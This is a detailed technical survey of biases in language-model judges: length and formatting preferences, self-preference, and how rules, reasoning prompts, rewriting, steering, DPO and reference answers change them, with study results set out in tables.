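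Zeng and colleagues tested the same judges with and without three rules in the prompt. One rule is to check first whether an answer carries out the instruction, and only then consider helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and so on. Another is about length: "Outputs should NOT contain more/less than what the instruction asks for". The last is to be objective and not be swayed by the order of the answers.

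The length rule is better than simply asking the judge to prefer short answers, because it also penalizes answers that stop too early. But it judges length against the literal request, and users often want a little more than they ask for. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, a strict judge could mark an answer down for adding that the egg should go straight into cold water afterwards.

The table gives accuracy on the adversarial pairs, averaged over both orders of the answers. All the judges date from 2023. The number in parentheses is the percentage of pairs the judge got right in both orders, which follows from the published accuracy and consistency.

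| Judge | No rules | Rules | Rules and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 (68) | 80.8 (76) | 76.6 (70) |
| PaLM 2 | 60.7 (48) | 65.2 (51) | 55.1 (25) |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.6 (20) | 37.1 (23) | 39.0 (14) |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.0 (9) | 30.6 (11) | 33.2 (10) |

The rules raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.7 points, and PaLM 2's and Llama 2's by 4.5 each. They did not help GPT-3.5, but the researchers had chosen the pairs to fool that model. GPT-4 improved by a similar amount in direct scoring, from 74.0% to 80.8%. The rules showed no sign of doing harm on the 100 ordinary pairs, where GPT-4's accuracy went from 93.5% to 95.5%.

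The length rule probably doesn't account for much of this improvement. GPT-4 gained 14.5 points on pairs where the wrong answer responded to a similar instruction from the same dataset, and 9.8 points where GPT-4 had written the similar instruction itself. It gained only 1.1 points where the wrong answer was a plausible but unhelpful response to the original instruction. The rules seem mainly to have helped GPT-4 spot answers to the wrong question, which is the purpose of the rule about carrying out the instruction. Zeng and colleagues did not test the rules one at a time, and LLMBar doesn't separate the effect of length from that of tone or formatting. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about length instructions, though it is good evidence that a strong judge from 2023 could apply written rules.

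### How an instruction can fail

Telling a judge to ignore length only works if it can assess an answer's content without relying on length, and some judges apparently can't. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges comparing answers to questions about images tend to choose whichever answer looks more informative. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the share of pairs where the more informative answer was wrong to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to only slightly above chance. More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge like this could ignore the word count and still favour long answers.

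Long answers are sometimes harder to judge, too. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on six datasets, without reference answers or rubrics. On three of the datasets, the judges' accuracy generally fell as the outputs got longer, though the six datasets showed no single trend. Accuracy doesn't directly measure which answers the judges prefer, but a judge that struggles to check a long answer may have to rely more on how thorough it looks.

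The opposite failure is over-correction, where the judge starts to penalise complete answers. A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer with probability

P(picks longer) = σ(u + φ − k)

where σ is the logistic function, u is the value the judge sees in the extra content, φ is the pull of length itself, and k is the effect of the instruction. Let φ be 0.5. A padded answer has u = 0, and let a fuller answer have u = 0.8. The judge then behaves as follows:

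| Effect of the instruction | Picks the padded answer | Picks the fuller answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 62% | 79% |
| Exact correction (k = 0.5) | 50% | 69% |
| Over-correction (k = 1.5) | 27% | 45% |

An over-corrected judge rejects the fuller answer more often than it picks it. Even the exact correction makes the judge worse at picking fuller answers, because its bias towards length had favoured the right choice. To improve the judge on both kinds of pair, the instruction would have to make it more sensitive to content, which a length penalty doesn't do.

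The right value of k also depends on the judge. On Soumik's padded pairs, Llama 3.3-70B strongly favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. An instruction strong enough to correct Llama's bias could make Claude penalise complete answers.

Experiments on reward models show that the same correction can have very different results. A reward model can't be told to ignore length, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed a length signal from five models. The test measured whether each model scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct solution was sometimes concise and sometimes a rewrite at least two to three times as long.

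One model, DeBERTa, was right 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Removing the length signal changed these figures to 46.6% and 45.8%. DeBERTa's earlier success on verbose solutions seems to have come from their length, since without that signal it did no better than chance. The other four models had been more accurate when the correct solution was concise. For them, removing the signal raised accuracy on verbose solutions by 2 to 19 points and barely changed accuracy on concise ones. Testing the correction only on DeBERTa, or only on the other four, would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion. Prompted judges may respond differently to a written instruction.

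*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests truncating every answer to a fixed length before judging, instead of instructing the judge to ignore length. This makes long answers equal in length, but an answer whose main point comes near the end loses it, and the judge will mark that answer down for a gap the truncation created.

### Asking for reasoning before the verdict

Another common instruction is to write a chain of thought before giving a verdict, in the hope that a judge that has to analyse both answers will rely less on how they look.

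Reasoning does help when the judge has to work something out. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt told it to solve the problem itself first, that fell to 6. When Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to two-digit additions, asking it to reason raised its accuracy from 63.9% to 84.3%.

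On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, however, adding reasoning to the rules lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.2 points and PaLM 2's by 10.1, as the earlier table shows. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning was often more biased towards the superficially better answer. Accuracy rose slightly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, but these gains are misleading because a pair with inconsistent verdicts counts as half right, so a judge that scores below 50% can raise its accuracy by becoming less consistent. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 39.0%, but the share of pairs it got right in both orders fell from 23% to 14%.

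One of Zheng and colleagues' examples suggests that making a judge explain itself before giving a verdict might not help much, because the same explanation can support either verdict. GPT-4, prompted to explain itself first, compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan and preferred the first, saying it was "more detailed". When the researchers reversed the order, it preferred the other answer and gave the same reason.

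Adding a second model that reasons about whether a verdict is biased may work better. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model. On a set of verbosity cases, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.0% for GPT-4o, from 52.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 76.0% to 95.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It barely changed on position-bias cases. The method requires running a second model, and accuracy on verbosity cases alone can't rule out over-correction.

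### What happened to five newer judges

Soumik's study is the most useful one here because it measured both agreement with humans and the preference for padding. The experiments ran from April to June 2025 on five judges from 2024 and 2025, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The main comparison covers five strategies:

- *Baseline*: a short prompt that asks for a verdict with reasoning.
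- *Swap*: the same prompt in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ.
- *Rubric*: scores on five criteria, with a separate verdict.
- *Reasoning*: an explicit step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- *Combined*: the rubric and the step-by-step analysis in one prompt, run in both orders.

The baseline already asks for some reasoning and the reasoning strategy makes a more demanding request, so comparing the two doesn't show how reasoning performs against no reasoning. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that match the human or expert label, with MT-Bench before the slash and LLMBar after it.

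| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
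| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy gave the highest agreement for Claude, Llama and Gemini Flash. For Claude, it corrected 69 wrong verdicts and made 23 correct ones wrong. Gemini Flash had the highest agreement of any judge and cost about 0.1 cents per comparison, compared with 1.5 cents for Claude using the same strategy. The changes for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were at most 1.5 points, too small to detect reliably with 400 pairs.

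The same strategy sharply lowered accuracy on LLMBar, where Llama's fell by 13 points to 53.5%. Every LLMBar pair has a right answer, so each tie the swap produces is an error. Reasoning in a single order worked better, giving four judges their best LLMBar results and making no difference to Gemini Pro. In 2023, however, it had lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

Better models may reason better, but fewer ties could also explain part of Claude's improvement. Claude called 98 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie at baseline, but only 14 with step-by-step reasoning. If the same thing happened on LLMBar, Claude would have gained accuracy just by picking a winner more often.

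#### Agreement set beside the preference for padding

The next table shows agreement on MT-Bench and results on the 50 padded pairs and the 25 cut-off pairs. Each cell lists results for the baseline, reasoning and combined strategies, in that order. A positive length score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

| Judge | Agreement (%) | Length score on padded pairs | Picks the complete answer (%) |
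|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0, 65.2, 69.5 | −0.12, +0.06, +0.14 | 100, 96, 100 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0, 65.4, 65.7 | −0.04, +0.26, +0.28 | 96, 92, 96 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0, 66.0, 69.5 | +0.44, +0.46, +0.56 | 88, 100, 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5, 65.5, 71.0 | +0.24, +0.32, +0.36 | 100, 96, 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0, 66.2, 65.5 | +0.40, +0.40, +0.32 | 100, 100, 88 |

Agreement rose for several judges, but their preference for padding mostly grew. The average length score across the five judges was +0.18 at baseline, +0.30 with reasoning and +0.33 with the combined strategy. Claude had the largest gain in agreement, and its length score changed sign. GPT-4o went from almost neutral to a clear preference for longer answers, and its agreement barely rose.

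Gemini Pro is the exception. With the combined strategy, its length score fell from +0.40 to +0.32, but it failed to choose the complete answer on 3 of the 25 cut-off pairs, after choosing it every time at baseline. This is consistent with over-correction, though three pairs are very few, and some of the failures could be ties that the swap produced.

Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. This is plausible, particularly for the combined prompt, whose rubric includes completeness and reasoning depth. A step-by-step analysis also lets the judge list what each answer contains, and there is more to list in the padded one. For Claude, the drop in ties may also matter. A judge that rarely declares a tie usually has to choose between the padded and unpadded answers, so even a slight preference for length will affect the score.

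The individual changes are uncertain. With 50 pairs, each length score has a standard error of up to about 0.14. If two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference could reach 0.20, so even GPT-4o's rise of 0.30 could be due to chance. The four increases also aren't independent, because all the judges read the same 50 pairs. Gu and colleagues point out that expanding an answer can change its fluency and style as well as its length.

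The longer answer came first in most of the pairs, so a stronger preference for the first answer would also have raised the score under the reasoning strategy. That preference can't easily explain the results under the combined strategy, which includes a position swap.

The study is also the work of one independent researcher, and its text is inconsistent about how many of the agreement gains on MT-Bench survive a correction for multiple tests. Some passages put the number at three and others at two. The published p-values suggest that the number depends on the test used. In the regression analysis, three gains survive: the combined strategy for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and reasoning for Claude. In McNemar's test, which compares the verdicts a strategy corrected with those it made wrong, only the two combined-strategy gains survive. Those two gains are therefore much better supported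 than any of the changes in length preference.

Soumik concludes that no strategy consistently reduced verbosity bias across the judges. The data are too limited to establish that reasoning makes the bias worse, but they don't support using a general request for reasoning to reduce it.

### Formatting remains

A length instruction also doesn't address formatting. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3-70B preferred Markdown (+0.40), though less strongly than Claude and the Gemini models did, and GPT-4o was closer to neutral (+0.10). On a sample of 30 pairs, the four judges other than GPT-4o chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. The human figure is rough, since the annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs and one of them was Soumik.

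Step-by-step reasoning reduced this preference in some judges. Claude's score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. For Claude, the same prompt moved the length score from −0.12 to +0.06, so it may have weakened one bias while strengthening another. Soumik recommends either putting all answers into the same format before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. Using one format is safer because it removes the difference before the judge sees the answers. Telling the judge to ignore formatting depends on its ability to comply, and Soumik did not test such an instruction.

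## Reducing self-preference in a single judge

When only one judge is available, it may have to grade its own answers. The simplest precaution is to leave the authors' names out of the prompt, as pairwise templates that call the answers A and B already do. Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on news summaries and showed that names can affect a judge's preference. But judges also favour their own answers when nothing identifies the author, so later countermeasures alter the answers, the judge's reasoning or the judge itself.

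### Disguising the judge's own answer

If a judge favours its own text because it recognises the writing, small changes of wording might stop this. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this idea on multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with a rival's, without names and in both orders. The researchers kept only consistent verdicts on pairs with exactly one correct answer. In these pairs, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) chose its own answer 73% of the time, but its answer was correct 66% of the time.

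The disguise replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms chosen by another model, Llama 3.3-70B. The swap made the judge more accurate when its own answer was the wrong one. The table gives percentages before and after the swap for four judges from 2025.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong | Accuracy at recognising its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 |
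| Kimi K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 |

Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to judges recognising their own answers less often. That is hard to believe for Mistral Small, which improved the most although it could barely recognise its own answers to begin with. The disguised answers probably weren't just worse, either, because judges reacted much less to the same swaps in other models' answers, and human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples.

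The swap also affects pairs where the judge was right to choose itself. Counting both kinds of pair, accuracy rose for six of nine judges. It fell by 1.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, two of the three judges in which Mahbub and Feng had found marked self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 had become better at rejecting its wrong answers, so it must have lost more accuracy by rejecting correct ones than it gained. Llama 3.1-8B improved the most, by 5.4 points, but it showed no self-preference on this test once Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, so its gain probably had some other cause.

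### Rewriting answers in one style

Since swapping two words seemed to help, Mahbub and Feng tried removing the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer. But judges then recognised their own answers more often and chose their own wrong answers more often.

The researchers' explanation is that a judge can still tell the answers apart by what they claim. Suppose the judge's own answer gives ten minutes for boiling an egg and the rival answer gives twelve. After paraphrasing, the two answers are similar in style, but the judge can still identify the one that gives ten minutes and favors it because it matches the judge's own view. If ten minutes is wrong, the judge has made an ordinary factual error, which paraphrasing can't correct.

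The paraphrase may also have damaged the rival's answer. A judge that got the question wrong has to restate an argument that contradicts its own answer, and could easily weaken it. The human quality check covered only the synonym swaps, so it can't rule this out.

Style does seem to affect the larger judges' choices. In another test, the researchers paired the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival. Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 then chose the correct option more often. The two smaller judges, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate.

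A third model can do the rewriting instead. Chen and colleagues, who devised the DBG score, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style. In the attractive style, the score of base Llama 3.1-8B, which has had no instruction training, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In the humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 8.4 to 5.9 and Qwen2.5-72B's from 2.0 to 1.2. None of the scores reached zero, and all these judges are from 2024.

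The drop for Llama may overstate the effect, because a judge that picks at random can also have a high DBG score. If such a judge picks its own answers 50% of the time and the gold judges pick them 31% of the time, its score is 19 points. If DeepSeek-V3 improves these weaker answers as it rewrites them, the gold judges might pick them 43% of the time, and the score would fall to 7 points without any change in the judge.

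Chen and colleagues checked whether rewriting changed the answers' meaning by converting the originals and rewrites into embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, and plotting them. The two sets largely overlapped, but such a plot is too coarse to reveal a corrected mistake or a missing caveat. Rewriting is also unsuitable when the judge is supposed to grade tone, clarity or concision, because the judge would be grading DeepSeek-V3's writing instead of the original.

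### Recognition and predictability

More recent tests bear on why these disguises work when they do. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges mark answers as meeting or failing individual criteria. Their measure compares how lenient a judge is towards itself and towards others:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

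A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook a failure in its own work.

They also asked nine open judges from 2025 whether they had written each answer. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for answers a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it didn't recognise, so judges were stricter with their own unrecognised code than with other models' code. The gap was much smaller on medical questions (1.01 against 0.78), and on instruction-following tasks the ratios were too close to distinguish (1.16 against 1.09).

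The coding result fits the recognition account well, but the causation could be reversed, because a judge that thinks code is correct may be more inclined to claim it as its own. Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing test suggests the same possibility, since its judges seemed to claim the answers they agreed with.

Changing the style and measuring the effect is more informative. Mahbub and Feng did this with programming answers from two 2024 Llama models. They had another model restructure the judge's incorrect code and discarded any rewrite that changed the output. If recognition were driving the verdicts, recognition and accuracy should have moved in opposite directions, but often they didn't. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.6%, while its recognition rate stayed at about 14%. Against GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-70B's recognition rate fell from 25.6% to 17.1%, while its accuracy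 stayed at 37.2%. The samples are small (the percentages fit sets of 22 and 43 pairs), but they give little support to the idea that restyling works by preventing recognition. It may instead make the mistakes easier to see.

Judges may instead favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. To test this, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the answers by their perplexity for each judge and compared answers within the same quarter of the range. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio should have fallen to 1. In the most predictable quarter, it was still 1.48 on coding tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.61. It was 1.03 on medical questions and 0.94 on instruction-following, where little self-preference remained.

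This suggests that predictability does not fully explain self-preference on coding tasks, though it may still contribute. A quarter of the range is wide enough that a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within it. The other three quarters provide almost no evidence, because judges' own answers rarely fall there.

### More reasoning

More reasoning by a judge doesn't seem to reduce its self-preference. Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two commercial judges from 2025 on the instruction-following tasks. The table gives the self-preference ratio, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

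| Effort | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) |
| Low | 1.71 (0.73–2.78) | 1.56 (1.15–2.08) |
| Medium | 1.48 (0.46–2.55) | 1.55 (1.12–2.06) |
| High | 1.60 (0.57–2.82) | 1.63 (1.14–2.25) |

GPT-5's results are too noisy to show a trend. At default effort, its answers failed only 32 criteria, and as judge it wrongly passed 7 of them. One more wrong pass would have raised the ratio by about 0.2, which is more than the difference between low and high effort.

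When Claude went from the default setting to low effort, the share of criteria it marked correctly rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. Both can happen if a judge gets better at catching all models' failures but improves least on its own. For example, a judge that goes from passing 37% of other models' failures to 16%, and from 36% of its own to 25%, makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, but its ratio rises from about 1 to about 1.6. Such a change would make the scores more accurate but might make the ranking less fair.

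Chain-of-thought prompting also has mixed effects. When Roytburg and colleagues retested it with their control, it reduced self-preference for some judges but tended to increase it for Qwen models and on general-knowledge questions (MMLU). Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. Against the same rival, the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of 2.6 points, and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 4.8. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, had 0.6. However, the gold judges gave QwQ a win rate of 92%, and the DBG score shrinks when one candidate is much better than the other, so its low score is weak evidence that it is fairer.

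Changing the structure of a judge's reasoning may reduce self-preference more than adding to the reasoning does. Yang and colleagues replaced the single overall comparison with a series of simpler ones, each about one dimension of quality. They borrowed the idea from research on people, who tend to fall back on shortcuts when a judgment is too complex. The method needs only a new prompt. They report that it reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in judges from 2024 and 2025.

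That reduction is useful but partial. It would lower the score of LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased judge in the study, from +0.307 to about +0.21. The score could also fall simply because the new prompt made judges less consistent.

### Warning, retraining or steering the judge

A natural first step is to tell the judge to be impartial. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared this instruction with two more invasive methods: further training and directly changing the judge's internal activations.

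Their judge was Llama 3.1-8B, from 2024. It compared its own one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM news articles with GPT-3.5's, in both orders, and the researchers discarded inconsistent verdicts. Three gold judges (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) decided by majority which summary was better. This sorted Llama's verdicts into three groups:

- *Illegitimate self-preference*: Llama chose its own summary and the gold judges chose GPT-3.5's.
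- *Legitimate self-preference*: Llama and the gold judges both chose Llama's summary.
- *Unbiased agreement*: Llama and the gold judges both chose GPT-3.5's summary.

A good countermeasure would reverse the verdicts in the first group and leave the other two alone.

The judge received a warning that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs because they recognize them and assign them low perplexity. The warning included an instruction to be aware of this bias but to "still select your own response if you feel it is objectively better". It reversed none of the illegitimate verdicts. This was one wording tested on one small model, so a stronger judge might respond differently.

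The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred outputs more likely than rejected ones. Here, the gold judges' choice was the preferred output.

#### How steering works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering adds a fixed vector to these activations while the model runs, without changing its weights:

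h′ = h + α·v

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. Barzdukas and colleagues worked mainly on layer 14 and built v in two ways.

The contrastive method records the activations behind unbiased and biased verdicts and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h | unbiased verdicts) − mean(h | biased verdicts)

If self-preference corresponds to a consistent direction in the activations, adding v should push the judge away from it.

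The optimisation method searches for v directly. It starts from prompts where Llama strongly preferred its own inferior summary, then adjusts v by gradient descent to minimise

loss = −log P(GPT-3.5's summary) − log(1 − P(Llama's own summary))

where each P is the probability of choosing that summary with the vector applied. This method needed far fewer examples. The researchers built vectors both from prompts that named the authors and from prompts that hid them.

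#### What steering did to correct verdicts

The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. High numbers are good in the first column and bad in the other two.

| Method | Illegitimate self-preference | Legitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 |
| Contrastive, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Contrastive, authors named | 97 | 93 | 20 |
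| Optimised, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Optimised, authors named | 23 | 78 | 83 |

The published figures for the warning are 0, 100 and 88. Read the same way, these would mean that the warning reversed every legitimate self-preference and no illegitimate one, which makes little sense. The last two figures are more likely the percentages of verdicts that stayed the same.

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the illegitimate verdicts, about twice as many as DPO. But the contrastive vectors also reversed around 90% of the legitimate ones. A judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would score 100, 100 and 0, and the contrastive results are close to that. Steering seems mostly to have replaced a preference for Llama with a preference for GPT-3.5.

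If each group had 100 verdicts, the contrastive vector built with authors hidden would correct 97 and spoil 110, while the optimised vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. DPO would correct 49 and spoil 19, making it the best of these methods. However, it seems to have been trained on all the labelled verdicts, so it may do worse on new ones.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge the damage to correct verdicts. They suggest that legitimate and illegitimate self-preference may correspond to different directions in the activations, or to no simple directions. They also suspect that the judge's sensitivity to the order of the summaries blurred the contrastive vectors.

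Even the 97% is a doubtful measure of success, because it depends on the gold judges being right. The researchers compared 283 of the gold judges' decisions with human judgments. Humans agreed with the gold judges on 84.7% of the legitimate cases and 90.5% of the unbiased agreements, but on only 43.8% of the illegitimate cases. If the human judgments are correct, Llama was right to choose its own summary in many of the cases that steering was supposed to correct.

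Five of the same researchers later worked on the control experiments by Roytburg and colleagues. On XSUM summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 20 points less likely to choose an inferior summary of their own than one by another model. The steering experiment had no such control, so some of the verdicts it reversed may have reflected the judge's uncertainty about which summary was better, regardless of who wrote them.

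## Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that can't determine the right answer has to rely on how an answer reads. Much of what looks like self-preference comes from this limitation. In the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed, judges were often nearly as likely to pick another model's wrong answer as their own. A reference answer lets the judge check each answer against one it can treat as correct.

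### How the reference enters the prompt

Zheng and colleagues published two templates for this in 2023. In the pairwise template, the judge receives the question, the reference, and answers A and B, in that order. It must compare both answers with the reference and correct any mistakes before naming a winner.

The direct-scoring template covers conversations with two questions and includes a reference answer for each, since the second question may depend on the first. One MT-Bench conversation asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then for an x that makes f(x) zero. The first answer is 0, so x = 2 answers the second. The judge can check a candidate's answers against both references without doing any algebra itself.

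Neither template specifies how closely an answer has to match the reference. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) showed their judges the reference for orientation but told them not to use it for grading. A reference answer can therefore serve as an answer key or as a hint, and results from one use may not carry over to the other.

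The reference can come from a human expert, a stronger model, or the judge itself. A human expert is the obvious choice but costs the most. A stronger model costs less, but any mistakes in its reference carry over into the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues tested having the judge write its own reference and found that it helped, even though such a reference contains nothing the judge couldn't have worked out anyway.

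### The MT-Bench mathematics test

Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 misjudged answers to problems it could solve. In one example, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280 when asked directly. As a judge comparing answers of $115 and $295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. In a logic puzzle about the price of fruit, both candidates gave the same wrong answer and GPT-4 accepted it, although it had solved the puzzle on its own.

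The candidates' answers seem to have misled the judge, GPT-4. Telling it to solve the problem first didn't fully prevent this, because the answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 often made exactly the same mistake as one of them. So the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate call, without seeing the candidates' answers, and then put its solution into the judge's prompt as the reference.

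GPT-4 judged answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten mathematics questions and failed in 14 of 20 cases. It failed in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given a reference answer.

The improvement over the plain prompt is large, but the reference may not explain all of it. The plain prompt includes an instruction to consider depth and detail, which the other two prompts lack. Comparing those two is fairer, but with ten questions, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance.

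The test also counts only one kind of error, so a judge that followed its reference too strictly and rejected correct answers that looked different from it would have had a perfect score.

### Questions the judge can't answer

A self-written reference can protect a judge from being misled, but only on questions the judge can solve. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge can't solve the question. They built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 finance questions with answers written by finance professionals, and had people label model answers as correct or incorrect. Judges then assessed the correctness of pairs of answers under three conditions: no reference, a reference written by the judge, and a reference written by a human. The researchers compared the verdicts with the human labels, separately for questions the judge could and couldn't answer.

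The questions are more open than school mathematics. One question in the *No Free Labels* dataset collection on Hugging Face asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting one company's ownership interest in another. A correct answer can take many forms, and an answer that confuses two of the methods may still read well.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and that expert-written references largely solved the problem. A judge whose average agreement with humans is high may therefore still be unreliable on the harder questions that separate the best candidates, since that average may come from questions it could answer.

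Developers sometimes train a model on its own verdicts, made without reference answers, assuming that those verdicts track whether an answer is correct. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that this assumption fails structurally, so the training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

A simple model shows why it matters who wrote the reference. Suppose the judge follows the reference with probability w and otherwise relies on its own impression. Then

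accuracy = w·r + (1 − w)·a

where r is how often following the reference leads to the right verdict, and a is the judge's accuracy without one. A reference helps if r is greater than a, and it does harm if r is smaller. For a self-written reference, r is high on questions the judge can solve and low on the rest.

The figures in the next table are invented. The judge follows the reference 80% of the time. Without a reference, it is right on 75% of pairs when it can solve the question itself and on 50% when it can't. A good reference leads to the right verdict 95% of the time. On questions the judge can't solve, a reference it wrote itself does so only 30% of the time.

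| Reference | Questions the judge can solve | Questions it can't solve | Average, if it can solve 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 68% |
| Written by the judge | 91% | 34% | 74% |
| Written by an expert | 91% | 86% | 90% |

In this example, the self-written reference raises average accuracy by six points but makes the judge much worse on hard questions. Before using one, it is worth checking how many of the questions the judge can solve, and reporting results separately for those it can and can't. A reference written by a stronger model would give results between the last two rows, depending on how often that model is right where the judge is wrong.

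Zheng and colleagues' result probably reflects favourable conditions, since they were trying to fix errors on problems that GPT-4 could often solve.

### A correct answer in different words

A judge has to interpret even a perfect reference. Philipp and colleagues included examples in their prompt to show how. One question asks which vitamin is important for blood clotting, and the reference is "vitamin K". The answer "phylloquinone" is correct because it is a chemical name for vitamin K, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is wrong because only one of those vitamins fits. Another question asks for the universal donor blood group, and the reference is "O negative", so "O" alone is wrong.

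A program that counted shared words would score these answers in the wrong order, because "phylloquinone" shares no words with its reference, while "O" matches half of its reference. Zheng and colleagues consider ROUGE and BLEU, two standard measures of overlap with a reference, ineffective for open-ended questions. A language-model judge can do better, but only if it recognizes the synonym. If it doesn't, the mismatch between the two terms might make it reject "phylloquinone" more confidently than it would have without a reference.

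The rest of the study shows how much disagreement is still possible, even when answers are only a word or short phrase. Philipp and colleagues had five models fill in the one missing term in each of 3,800 questions from a set of German medical flashcards, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine model judges from 2025 and 2026 could see the flashcard's answer as they marked the models' answers correct or incorrect.

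On the 200 questions that all ten physicians rated, two physicians gave the same verdict about 84% of the time on average. Individual physicians agreed with the consensus of the other nine on 88.3% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus of all ten on 87.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini on 84.5%. The small Gemma 3 4B agreed on only 69.2%, so seeing the reference answer wasn't enough to make a weak model a strong judge.

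The best judges' high agreement with the physicians calls for some caution. The physicians saw the same reference as the judges, so a mistake on a flashcard could have misled both. Nobody ran the judges without the reference, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the agreement.

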